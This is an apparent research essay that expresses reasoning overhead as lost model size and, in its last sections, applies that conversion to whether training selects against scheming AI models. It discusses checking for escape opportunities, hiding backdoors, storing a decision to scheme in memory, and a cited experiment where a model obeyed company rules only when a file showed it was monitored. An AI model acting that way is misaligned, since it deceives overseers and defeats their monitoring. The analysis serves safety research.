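Independent samples are a poor replacement for sequential steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites tests of Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, in which each additional chained operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. If that continued for ten more operations, a model would need 1,000 to 59,000 times as many samples to succeed as often. Codex was writing programs token by token, so this isn't a pure test of serial depth.

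### The unproved assumption

The shuffling argument assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow as the logarithm of the input length. Following shuffles of five cards is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if the two classes are equal, fixed-depth circuits can follow any number of shuffles, and the theorem does not rule out a transformer that does so in one pass. The more general claim that written steps add power rests on a weaker assumption, and fails only if fixed-depth circuits can solve everything that deeper circuits of similar size can.

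Whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ still seems to be open, although AI systems settled several old questions about computation in 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI in November that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of algebraic problems. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain search problems take. Neither result decides whether TC⁰ equals NC¹, but the second shows that a widely held assumption about hardness can be false.

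Two other results avoid the assumption. Li and colleagues proved that a model that stores each number with a fixed number of bits can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. Following the shuffles is provably outside AC⁰, but so is the light-switch problem, which a one-layer transformer learned in their experiments, so this bound has little bearing on inputs of ordinary length. Chen and colleagues (2024), cited in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, proved limits for transformers with several layers without any unproved assumption. These limits depend on the number of attention heads, the width of each head and the numerical precision, so a large enough model could avoid them.

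### Why a rate doesn't carry over to other tasks

Most benchmarks mix questions that need facts, questions that need steps in order, and questions that mainly reward trying many approaches. Suppose that doubling a model's size adds 6 points on the first kind, 1 on the second and 3 on the third, while doubling its tokens adds 0, 5 and 3. The exchange exponent is the gain from tokens divided by the gain from size, so it is 0, 5 and 1 for the three kinds. For a whole benchmark, it is the average gain from tokens divided by the average gain from size.

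| Facts | Serial steps | Search | Exponent | Tokens needed at half the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 6.7× |
| one third | one third | one third | 0.80 | 2.4× |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.86 | 1.5× |

Every row uses the same models. With equal shares, the exponent is 0.80, well below 2, the plain average of 0, 5 and 1. Factual questions lower it this much because model size matters most for them.

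Many questions depend on several facts, which makes the limit stricter. If a large model knows 90% of the relevant facts and a small one knows 60%, the large model will know all three facts that a question depends on 73% of the time, and the small one 22%. Unless the small model can look up the facts it lacks, no amount of reasoning will let it answer more than 22% of such questions, apart from lucky guesses.

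Ouro, a looped model by Zhu and colleagues, compares better with larger models on mathematics than on a broad exam. With 1.4 billion parameters and four repetitions, it scored 67.4% on the exam, MMLU, between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Interpolating between their scores gives Ouro an effective size of about 2.5 billion parameters. On MATH-500 it scored 82.4%, well above the 62.3% of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The models learned from different data, and Ouro's may have contained more mathematics, so the repetitions probably explain only part of the difference.

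## Expressing a fixed reasoning overhead as a loss of model size

An exchange rate can also express a loss of inference-time compute as a loss of parameters. If a model has to spend part of its token budget on something other than the assigned task, such as writing a report for someone else before it starts, it will do somewhat worse on the task. The rate gives the size of a model without this overhead that would perform equally well using the whole budget on the task. This size is the first model's effective parameter count.

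### The conversion

The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the overhead of s tokens from the budget of T tokens. The fraction left for the task is 1 − s/T.
2. Find the exchange exponent ε between parameters and tokens for that kind of task.
3. Raise the fraction to the power ε and multiply by the model's size:

N_eff = N(1 − s/T)^ε.

If performance is a·ln N + b·ln T, where N is model size and T is the inference budget, then an ordinary model of size N_eff scores a·ln N_eff + b·ln T. A model of size N that spends s of its budget on overhead scores a·ln N + b·ln(T − s). Setting these equal and writing ε for b/a gives N_eff = N(1 − s/T)^ε. When s is much smaller than T, N_eff is close to N(1 − ε·s/T), so the percentage loss of size is about ε times the percentage of the budget that the overhead takes.

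As an example, say the side work takes 500 tokens. By the GPQA-Diamond estimate, generating 14.4 times as many tokens replaces a tenfold increase in training compute. Equivalent training compute therefore scales as the number of tokens to the power 0.86, and equivalent parameter count as the number of tokens to the power 0.43 under the square-root rule.

| Token budget | Share taken by the overhead | Loss of parameters | Loss of training compute |
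|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 26% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A 70-billion-parameter model would therefore perform like one with 52 billion parameters in the first row, 68.5 billion in the second and just under 70 billion in the third. The linear approximation gives a loss of 22% instead of 26% in the first row and is accurate in the other two.

Only about the first digit of these figures can be trusted. The GPQA exponent could be anywhere from 0.43 to 1.29 in training compute, which puts the middle row's parameter loss between 1.1% and 3.3%. That range assumes the square-root rule. If all the extra training compute had gone into parameters instead, the loss would be the 4.3% in the last column.

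### The Hex rate, by steps and by FLOPs

The exchange rate for Hex, a factor of about 15, is close to the 14.4 for GPQA, but Jones counted FLOPs for Hex and Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens for GPQA.

The equivalent loss of model size depends on whether the smaller model, without the overhead, gets the same number of steps as the original or the same number of FLOPs. At equal FLOPs it takes more steps, since each one uses less compute, and the extra steps make it stronger. It therefore has to be smaller still to perform as badly as the model with the overhead. An exponent of ε at equal steps becomes ε/(1 − ε) at equal FLOPs, which raises it from 0.30 to 0.43 for Hex and from 0.43 to 0.76 for GPQA.

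The table shows the loss of parameters when the overhead takes 5% of the budget (500 of 10,000 tokens, or 25 nodes of a 500-node search) and when it takes 50%.

| Rate | 5%, equal steps | 5%, equal FLOPs | 50%, equal steps | 50%, equal FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.5% | 2.2% | 19% | 26% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 2.2% | 3.8% | 26% | 41% |

For a 5% overhead, measuring in steps or in FLOPs changes the equivalent loss of model size by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Whether the task is a board game or a science exam changes it by about as much.

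The equal-FLOPs version also fails when ε is 1 or more, as it was for some of the small models in the repeated-sampling experiments. Shrinking such a model at equal FLOPs makes it no worse, so no smaller model performs as poorly as the one with the overhead, and the overhead can't be expressed as a loss of size. The rest of this section compares models at equal steps.

### Fixed and proportional overheads

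A fixed overhead takes the same number of tokens whatever the budget, so each tenfold increase in the budget makes the loss of model size about ten times smaller. With a proportional overhead that always takes 5% of the tokens, the loss stays at 2.2% as long as the exponent stays the same.

Which kind applies depends on how often the model has to do the work. Suppose an agent has a budget of 100,000 tokens for a task of 20 steps. If it does 500 tokens of side work once, it loses 0.2% of its effective size. If it repeats the work at every step, the overhead is 10,000 tokens and the loss is 4.4%. Longer tasks with more steps wouldn't reduce that loss.

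A larger model with the same token budget loses the same percentage if the side work takes the same number of tokens. The absolute loss grows with model size. A 2.2% loss is 220 million parameters for a 10-billion-parameter model and 22 billion for a trillion-parameter model.

If side work followed the best estimate from Laber and colleagues for their list task, a model ten times larger would need 467 tokens instead of 500, and its loss of model size at a budget of 10,000 tokens would be 2.0% instead of 2.2%. At one end of their 95% interval, the larger model would need 239 tokens and lose 1.0%, and at the other it would need 889 and lose 3.9%. So it isn't known whether a fixed overhead takes fewer or more tokens as models grow, though little change seems most likely.

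A larger model might need fewer tokens for the assigned task too. The percentage loss depends on the ratio s/T, so it doesn't change if the model needs half as many tokens for both the task and the side work, and developers halve its budget to match. If only the task gets shorter, the side work takes a larger share and the loss rises.

If the budget is fixed in FLOPs, a model ten times larger gets only a tenth as many tokens, so the same 500 tokens take half of its budget instead of 5%. The model then loses the equivalent of 26% of its size instead of 2.2%. A fixed overhead therefore becomes negligible with scale only if token budgets grow.

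Ruiloba Portilla grouped recent models by the half-year in which they were released and found that the token budget at which scores peak has generally risen so far. The main exception was a test of long documents.

### Other handicaps stated in units of scale

Researchers have expressed several other handicaps and improvements as changes in model size or training compute, usually because the original units were hard to interpret.

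A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that people can understand the features individually. The reconstruction is imperfect. To see how much it loses, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues replaced GPT-4's state at one layer with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder and ran the rest of the model as usual (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

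When an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces a model's internal state, earlier work scored the result against a baseline in which the state is set to zero. By that measure the autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the performance, but setting the state to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore asked how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, and found that it was 10% of GPT-4's. Under the square-root rule, such a model would have about a third of GPT-4's parameters.

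Low numerical precision is closer to a reasoning overhead, because it also has a dial that a developer can turn. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but rounds the values. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models at 3 to 16 bits and found that the loss fitted the usual scaling law if they replaced N with

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where P is the number of bits per parameter and γ is a fitted constant. Rounding the network's intermediate values and its key-value cache adds two more factors of the same form. The factors multiply, so three reductions to 90% leave 73% of the parameters. The models were small, mostly 30 to 220 million parameters, and Kumar and colleagues looked only at loss, not at performance on tasks.

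Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, fitted a simpler law in which each kind of compression has one constant multiplier:

| Compression during training | Effective parameters |
|---|---|
| Parameters in 4 bits | 92% |
| Parameters in 1 bit | 47% |
| Parameters and intermediate values in 8 bits | 86% |
| Parameters and intermediate values in 4 bits | 75% |
| Half of the parameters set to zero | 87% |

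On this scale, an overhead that takes half of a token budget reduces effective model size about as much as training in 4 bits throughout. The comparison is loose because one figure comes from scores on science questions and the other from loss on web text.

The two groups disagree about low precision. Kumar and colleagues put the best training precision at 7 to 8 bits and expected that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger. Frantar and colleagues found much smaller losses and suggest that 4 bits may be the best choice. An effective parameter count evidently depends on the training method and the fitted formula as well as on the handicap, in this case low precision. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses an effective count that depends on precision.

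For improvements, the corresponding unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* by comparing two models with the same training compute C, one with the improvement and one without. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training compute the plain model would need to match the improved one.

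Their table provides a rough check on the GPQA exponent of 0.86. On many benchmarks, asking a model to think step by step improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than 9, and used about ten times as much inference compute. That implies an exponent of at least ln 9/ln 10, or 0.95, in training compute, which is slightly higher. The agreement is encouraging, but the evidence is indirect because the models date from 2023 or earlier and the comparison starts from answers with almost no reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla reports a similar, tenfold gain from reasoning for later models on GPQA and two mathematics tests.

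Davidson and colleagues warn that an improvement can match a given increase in training compute on one benchmark without being as useful overall. For example, training a model to follow instructions improved its instruction following by more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but didn't improve its results on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower bounds.

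A handicap can also vary across subjects and model sizes. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the compute, while its scores on other subjects showed no noticeable drop. The figure of 7,000 is probably rough, because it exceeds the ratio between the most and least compute used for their models and so seems to rely on extrapolating the baseline's curve. The penalty also grew with model size, so a single multiplier would not describe it.

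Gao, Kumar, Frantar, and Rathi and Radford all built the handicapped model, measured its loss, and then looked up which ordinary model had the same loss. The conversion for reasoning overhead instead predicts how much the model will lose from a rate that other models showed on a benchmark, so its accuracy depends on the assumptions behind that prediction.

### Small losses, flat curves and parallel work

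The GPQA rate covers a range of about 560 to 8,100 tokens per question. A 500-token overhead reduces a budget of 100,000 tokens by half a per cent, but that budget is about twelve times the top of the range. Applying the formula there means assuming that the slope stays the same.

The exponent is probably smaller at longer budgets. Suppose it is proportional to the number of reasoning tokens raised to the power −γ, just as it falls with the number of samples in the additive law for repeated sampling. Let γ be 0.3, and let the exponent be 0.43 at 2,100 tokens, the middle of the measured range on a logarithmic scale. The exponent is then 0.27 at 10,000 tokens, which reduces the estimated loss from 2.2% to 1.4%, and 0.14 at 100,000 tokens, which reduces it from 0.2% to 0.07%. The choice of 0.3 is arbitrary, but for any positive γ, holding the exponent at 0.43 overestimates the loss at long budgets.

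Beyond some point the curve may be completely flat. Ruiloba Portilla found that in every release period scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens, and that in most periods the models using the most tokens didn't have the highest scores. If a model has more tokens than it can use, the overhead would add cost and delay without lowering its score.

If a model stops as soon as it has an answer, cutting its budget from 10,000 tokens to 9,500 affects only the questions that would have taken between 9,500 and 10,000. The model fails those unless it can shorten its reasoning, for instance by skipping a repeated check. The effect on a benchmark therefore depends on how many questions fall in that range, which an exchange rate fitted across many models doesn't measure.

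The formula also assumes that every token goes either to the task or to the side work, but in practice one token can serve both. Even meaningless filler raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on factual questions, so side work might partly make up for the tokens it takes away from the task. It could also do extra harm by distracting the model from the question.

Some side work may need no tokens, because a network can carry out several computations at once within a forward pass. The side work then competes with the main task for the network's capacity instead of its time. s is therefore zero, so the formula gives no loss, even though there may be one.

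*ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual models, measures a load of this kind. Adding languages to a model's training makes it worse at each of them, because they share the same parameters. To handle four times as many languages without getting worse at any, a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the training data. A model that took on the extra languages without growing would effectively have the capacity of one with 29% fewer parameters.

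The load is much smaller than that of four separate models, partly because learning one language helps the model learn the others. The larger model needs 32% less text in each language. Side work that uses the same skills as the assigned task might similarly add little load, while unrelated side work might add more. But the languages share the model throughout training, so there is no reason to expect the figure of 1.4 to apply to a single extra computation.

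### How many questions reveal a one-point drop

Testing a model with and without the overhead would avoid these assumptions. This is difficult because benchmark scores vary with the questions chosen for the test and with the model's answers, which differ between attempts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions. To detect a difference δ in accuracy 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a test needs about

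n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/δ²

questions. Here ω² measures how much the gap between the two models varies from question to question, σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness of each model's answers, and K is the number of answers per question. The formula assumes that both models answer the same questions, which removes the noise from one of them getting an easier test.

In Miller's example, questions range evenly from impossible to certain, the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5, and the answers have no randomness. Miller sets ω² to 1/9 and calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, but these assumptions give an ω² of 1/12, which lowers the number to 727. Because the number of questions is proportional to 1/δ², detecting a one-point difference takes nine times as many, or about 6,500. If the models' answers do vary and each model answers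 each question only once, a one-point difference takes about 32,700.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the total noise in the brackets is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that total is 0.21, and detecting a one-point drop takes about 16,500 questions with one answer each, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions.

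Repeated answers help a lot when the two models are nearly the same, as a model with and without an overhead would be. The same questions are hard for both, so most of the noise comes from the randomness of the answers, which averaging reduces. In one of Wang's comparisons, between two training runs that started from the same model, the noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth as large as the noise from the answers. With that ratio and 36 answers per question, about 900 questions would be enough. Miller points out that some tests avoid the randomness by using the probability the model assigns to the right answer, but this doesn't work when the model reasons before answering.

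Those numbers assume independent questions. Questions that come in groups carry less information, and on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. The same precision would then take nine times as many questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Reaching the reported precision would take roughly three to six times as many questions. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a large public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

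A one-point drop is also larger than most of the losses in the worked example. If doubling a model's size adds 5 points to its score, a one-point drop is equivalent to losing about 13% of its parameters, or 27% of its tokens at the GPQA exponent. An overhead of 500 tokens takes up that much of the budget only if the budget is about 1,800 tokens or less. The table applies Wang's rule at 70% accuracy.

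| Token budget | Drop in score from a 500-token overhead | Questions needed, one answer each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 3,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 points | 650,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 points | 68 million |

No existing test of this kind could show the last two losses directly. An experimenter could instead give the model much more side work, such as 5,000 tokens out of 10,000, which should lower the score by about 2.2 points, and then scale that loss down to 500 tokens. This scaling again assumes a constant slope, but testing several sizes of overhead would at least show whether the curve flattens as the overhead shrinks.

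## What the conversion says about the cost of scheming

A scheming model has to work out that performing well in training will help it gain power later for its own goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argues that this reasoning takes computation away from the assigned task. A model whose goal is the task itself can skip this reasoning and should perform slightly better. Since training rewards performance, this speed argument is a reason to expect fewer schemers.

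### What a schemer has to work out

Carlsmith describes three kinds of extra reasoning:

1. A schemer has to decide to play along. Starting from a goal that reaches beyond the current training episode, it must conclude that it should score well now.
2. It has to keep checking whether it could escape or take over, and whether an apparent opportunity is a trap.
3. It may also work against its developers during training, for example by hiding backdoors in the code it writes. It then has to avoid getting caught.

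Deciding to scheme probably takes little reasoning. Checking whether it is safe to act seems harder, at least for models only somewhat more capable than humans. Carlsmith compares it to planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick people into crimes. Sabotage would be harder still and can also lower the model's reward directly, but a model can scheme without it.

People who worry most about scheming tend to expect all of this to be easy for a sophisticated model. Carlsmith grants that deception takes little effort when the deceiver is far more capable than its opponents, as when an adult plays a bluffing game with children.

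How much extra computation a schemer needs also depends on which model it is compared with. A model that wants reward for its own sake also has to work out what training rewards, so compared with that model, a schemer's only extra work is the reasoning that connects reward to its long-term goal, and the checking.

### A thousandth of the compute against a millionth of the parameters

Schemers may have an advantage in simplicity. In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argues that a model that values exactly what its developers intend must store a description of that goal in its parameters. A schemer can have any long-term goal, such as collecting as many gold coins as possible, and work out what its developers want when it needs to know. On this view, a schemer needs more computation but fewer parameters, and it can use the spare ones to do better at the task.

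Carlsmith compares the two effects for an imaginary model with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If the model spends at least ten steps deciding to play along before starting the task, the decision uses about 0.1% of the compute.

Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses 1% of its parameters to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the total. A schemer with a simpler goal than honesty probably saves far fewer parameters than that, because it has to understand honesty anyway to do well in training. It saves only the parameters that would turn the concept into a goal, which Carlsmith puts at perhaps 100.

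Carlsmith concludes that scheming's disadvantage in speed probably outweighs its advantage in simplicity. But 0.1% of a model's compute could in principle matter less than 0.0001% of its parameters, because the two percentages measure different things. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and invites readers who know more about the trade-off between parameters and serial steps to improve it.

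### Converting the compute into parameters

Exchange exponents give that trade-off. The conversion below is new; neither Carlsmith nor the researchers who measured the rates made it. By the formula in the previous section, losing 0.1% of the steps is equivalent to losing a share of the parameters equal to 0.1% times the exponent.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Equivalent loss of parameters | In a trillion-parameter model |
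|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, equal steps | 0.30 | 0.03% | 300 million |
| GPQA-Diamond, equal steps | 0.43 | 0.04% | 430 million |
| Looped models, φ = 0.46 | at most 0.46 | at most 0.046% | at most 460 million |
| Steps counted as layers | 1 | 0.1% | 1 billion |

The simpler goal saves at most a million parameters, so after conversion the compute used for the reasoning is 300 to 1,000 times larger than the saving. Carlsmith's ranking therefore still holds unless the exponent is below about 0.001. If the goal saves only 100 parameters, the exponent would have to be below one ten-millionth to change the ranking.

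The looped models are the best match for steps inside a forward pass because φ measures the gain from running more layers in sequence. The Hex and GPQA rates are for nodes and tokens, each of which takes a whole forward pass. The value of 0.46 is an upper limit for the main looped design because layers that run only once lower the exponent.

Even φ doesn't fit exactly, because looped models reuse their layers, whereas each of the 1,000 layers in Carlsmith's model has its own parameters. If each layer performs ten steps, the decision takes up one whole layer, so the task loses that layer's billion parameters as well as its computation. The last row of the table covers this case. φ also comes from the average loss on ordinary text, in models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Losing ten steps could matter far more on a problem that needs every available step in order.

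The exponent could also be much smaller. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi fitted a law with a ceiling to looped models. Under that law, the exponent is about 0.01 for a model that runs all its layers eight times, and it falls below 0.001 after about a dozen repetitions. A network with far more depth than it can use might therefore reverse Carlsmith's ranking. But the cost of scheming would then be less than a millionth of the model's parameters, so neither effect would matter much.

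Carlsmith's model is also unusually deep. In a model with 100 layers and the same ten steps per layer, the decision would take 1% of the steps, equivalent to at most 0.46% of the parameters.

The conversion assumes that speed and simplicity matter only because they affect performance. Training might also favour the simpler of two algorithms that perform equally well, and a rate based on performance can't measure that preference. Carlsmith accepts that a strong enough preference would change the comparison, but sees no reason to expect one that strong.

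*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 post, addresses this preference by asking whether training penalizes storing a useful fact more than working it out again each time. Its author guesses that storage is penalized less, because working out a fact means considering several wrong candidates first. If so, a model that stores the intended goal has an advantage over a schemer that works it out each time. The author calls this intuition vague, and the post does not measure the exchange rate.

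### Parallel processing and stored conclusions

The 0.1% figure assumes the model does nothing else while it decides. If one part of the network worked on the task while another worked on the scheme, the decision would use capacity instead of time.

That cost could still exceed the benefit of a simpler goal. The simplicity advantage would disappear if scheming needed more than a million parameters of its own, which is a thousandth of one layer in Carlsmith's model. But scheming might need very few, because a schemer could use the same planning ability that it uses for the task. Hubinger assumes that it would. Parallel processing therefore reduces the cost by an unknown amount and makes the ranking less certain.

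A schemer could also avoid repeating the decision by storing the conclusion that it should do well in training. Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion may take up parameters, as a goal does. If it takes up as many parameters as the intended goal would have, the schemer saves computation but loses its simplicity advantage. Training might also keep the conclusion and remove the long-term goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

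*The Speed + Simplicity Prior* describes a schemer that relies on storage as far as possible. It stores both the intended goal and its own, and pursues the intended one until a quick check indicates that it has left training, such as whether anyone has factorised RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. This schemer is almost as fast as a model that has only the intended goal. But the check takes slightly more computation and the additional goal takes slightly more parameters, so selecting for speed or simplicity would not favour it.

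Memory that lasts from one episode to the next is a bigger problem for the speed argument. Suppose a model spends 500 tokens deciding to scheme, writes down the conclusion and uses it in 1,000 episodes of 10,000 tokens each. Apart from the few tokens needed to read the note, the decision takes 0.005% of the total tokens. At the GPQA exponent, that is equivalent to losing 0.002% of the model's parameters. The post suggests that there may be no effective pressure for speed with such memory, and recommends avoiding this kind of memory.

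### Larger budgets and repeated checks

Deciding to scheme takes a fixed number of tokens, so it uses a smaller share of the budget as budgets grow. Checking for opportunities must be repeated, because the situation changes and an earlier answer may no longer be right. For an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens, at the GPQA exponent, a single 50-token decision is equivalent to losing about 0.02% of its parameters, while 20-token checks at each of 200 steps are equivalent to losing 1.7%.

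A schemer could check less often and wait for an unmistakable opportunity. Carlsmith notes that waiting has disadvantages for the schemer too, because its developers get more time to make AI systems safe and the schemer may have to help them.

### Whether training would remove a schemer

Even if scheming lowers performance, training won't necessarily remove it. Whether it does depends on training slack, the degree to which training fails to penalise small losses of performance. Carlsmith thinks that differences as small as 0.1% of compute could easily be lost in the noise. He suggests that the length of a model's scratchpad, or the point at which developers stop training, might matter more.

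The conversion supports this concern. If doubling a model's size adds 5 points to its score, as in the previous section's example, losing 0.046% of its parameters lowers the score by about 0.003 points. At 70% accuracy, a test would need about 1.5 billion questions to detect the difference reliably. Even with ten million graded attempts, the random variation would be more than four times as large as the difference.

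However, a disadvantage doesn't have to be statistically significant to affect training. Training adjusts the parameters a little after each batch of attempts, so a very small disadvantage could add up if it pushed in the same direction every time. The calculation shows that the pressure would be weak compared with the noise, but it doesn't rule out that the pressure would eventually succeed.

There may also be stronger pressure in favour of scheming. Hubinger's talk compares a schemer with a model that has a slightly wrong idea of what its developers want. The second model loses reward whenever its mistake affects its behaviour, even if it knows better. A schemer uses everything it knows about training to score well. A mistake that spoiled one attempt in 30,000 would lower the score by as much as the 0.003 points above. The speed argument therefore matters most when the alternative to a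 schemer is a model whose goal already leads to nearly perfect behaviour in training.

Current reasoning models seem to use many more tokens than they need. *ExpThink* (2026) describes a training method from earlier work that shortened responses by over 70% while recovering accuracy. A schemer could replace some of the unneeded tokens with scheming and lose little or no task performance.

One cause is how developers train these models. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, reinforces the attempts at a problem that score above their group's average. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a model trained this way that kept recalculating and expressing doubt about its results. Because the reward is spread over the whole attempt, including many tokens that contribute little, it puts less pressure on the decisive steps. It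 would probably also put little pressure on a short passage of scheming in a long chain of thought.

Removing this slack isn't easy. According to *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025), shortening a model's reasoning risks a sharp drop in performance, and a length penalty can come to dominate training, after which accuracy gradually declines. Developers who want accurate models therefore have a reason to tolerate some unnecessary tokens.

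### The prediction about DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A late-2025 post, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, guesses that speed costs don't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained this model with GRPO and put no pressure on its chain of thought to look harmless.

The post proposes a test in which researchers would start with a model that writes a short passage of scheming at the beginning of its scratchpad, then give it about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero received, with a mild penalty for length. The author gives a 75% probability that the scheming would survive if the experiment were done well. The author is often more confident in the general claim than in the specific test, which could fail for unrelated reasons.

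The prediction depends on training slack and on poor exploration in GRPO. If every attempt at a problem begins with a similar passage of scheming, the passage lowers every attempt's reward by about the same amount. Subtracting the group's average reward then removes most of this effect from the training signal. GRPO can reinforce leaving out the passage only if the model sometimes leaves it out.

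A length penalty would increase the pressure against scheming, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty deducts 0.1 for every 10,000 tokens, and the scheming takes 100 tokens of a 10,000-token budget. The penalty for those tokens is 0.001, while the loss of accuracy, under the same assumptions as before, reduces the expected reward by only about 0.0003. Even a mild penalty could therefore put more pressure on scheming than the lost computation, although both amounts are tiny compared with the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer.

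A search of recent papers did not find this experiment. The closest result is in *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026). They trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, to value helping as many people as possible over time and to follow rules only because of their consequences. They also taught it to recognise monitoring, without showing it any examples of scheming.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to enforce company rules that conflicted with this goal. In one task, a sales agent had to push an expensive plan on customers who needed only the free one. The model could check a file to find out whether anyone was monitoring it. Every training episode was monitored, so a model that always obeyed and one that obeyed only when watched would earn the same reward.

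The table gives the percentage-point difference between how often the model obeyed with and without monitoring. The figures after training are averages over four runs.

| Company rule | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the expensive plan | 10 | 95 |
| Skip code checks for free users | 1 | 61 |
| Withhold answers on sensitive topics | 18 | 43 |

Reinforcement learning made scheming much more common, even though it didn't specifically reward scheming. In at least 92% of monitored episodes after training, the model obeyed because of its reasoning about monitoring. The result appeared fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in Nvidia's Nemotron models.

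This doesn't settle the prediction about DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training lasted only 20 steps, with 128 attempts per step, and the reward didn't penalise length. In some runs, the difference began to shrink with further training for two of the rules. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues say that 20 steps are too few to tell whether the model would eventually obey all the time.

The scheming also had a benefit that the speed argument leaves out. Before reinforcement learning, the model obeyed in at most a fifth of monitored episodes. When it did, it was usually because disobeying might get it taken out of service and prevent it from helping people later. Scheming was thus the main way the model could get a higher reward, so training reinforced it. The proposed experiment would instead test whether scheming persists in a model that could score just as well without it.

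Comments on the 2025 post provide less direct evidence. One commenter describes a version of an OpenAI model that reasoned at great length about how it would be graded, and did this much more as reinforcement learning continued. Training evidently doesn't always remove long passages about the training process. But such reasoning may raise a model's score, and a model can think about its grader without having any long-term goal.

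The post's author doubts the speed argument but still lowered their estimate of the probability of scheming from about 25% to 15% for the first AI systems that could speed up safety research tenfold. The main reasons don't require scheming to slow a model down much. Models learn most of their reasoning from human text, which rarely contains this sort of scheming, and the same parameters produce both short answers and long chains of thought.

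### Larger models and simpler algorithms

Hubinger agrees that schemers are at a disadvantage on speed, but he doubts that developers can make much use of this. In the 2022 talk, he argues that larger models do better because they have enough computation to run simpler algorithms, and that simpler algorithms generalise better to new data. A strong bias towards speed would therefore make models worse, and developers would move away from it as they built more capable systems.

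Hubinger's evidence is a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data can fall, rise to a peak at about the size where the model just fits its training data, and then fall again. He treats the smallest model that fits the data as the one a speed bias would select. That model is at the peak, so it generalises worst.

One reply, which Carlsmith attributes to Rohin Shah, is that current models don't fit their training data and aren't at the peak that double descent describes, so double descent is weak evidence about the effect of making them somewhat faster. The evidence also comes from comparing models of different sizes, whereas the speed argument is about two algorithms inside networks of the same size.

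*The Speed + Simplicity Prior* adds that developers already have to limit thinking time, because with a fixed training budget, doubling the computation per episode halves the number of episodes. Its author expects some pressure for speed to do little harm to performance. The length penalties used to train Kimi K3 and Inkling apply such pressure directly.

The simplicity benefit also shrinks as models grow. If a concept still takes a million parameters in a model with ten trillion, its share of the parameters falls from 0.0001% to 0.00001%. The share of steps needed for the decision doesn't fall if the model becomes wider without becoming deeper. So larger models may use simpler algorithms in general without giving schemers a larger advantage from simpler goals.

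Chains of thought could create a different kind of speed bias. Hubinger suggests that if training favours the shortest adequate chain for each question, scheming would be unnecessary extra work on easy questions, but the model might still scheme on hard questions that need a lot of reasoning anyway.

Developers could try to increase the cost of scheming. Carlsmith mentions putting models under more time pressure, limiting their compute and setting traps that take more thought to detect. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers whether a sharp enough speed bias would "squeeze out" the reasoning that deception needs. It counters that, with sufficiently varied tasks and large models, both speed and simplicity favour systems that have learned how to learn, and these systems might still be deceptive.

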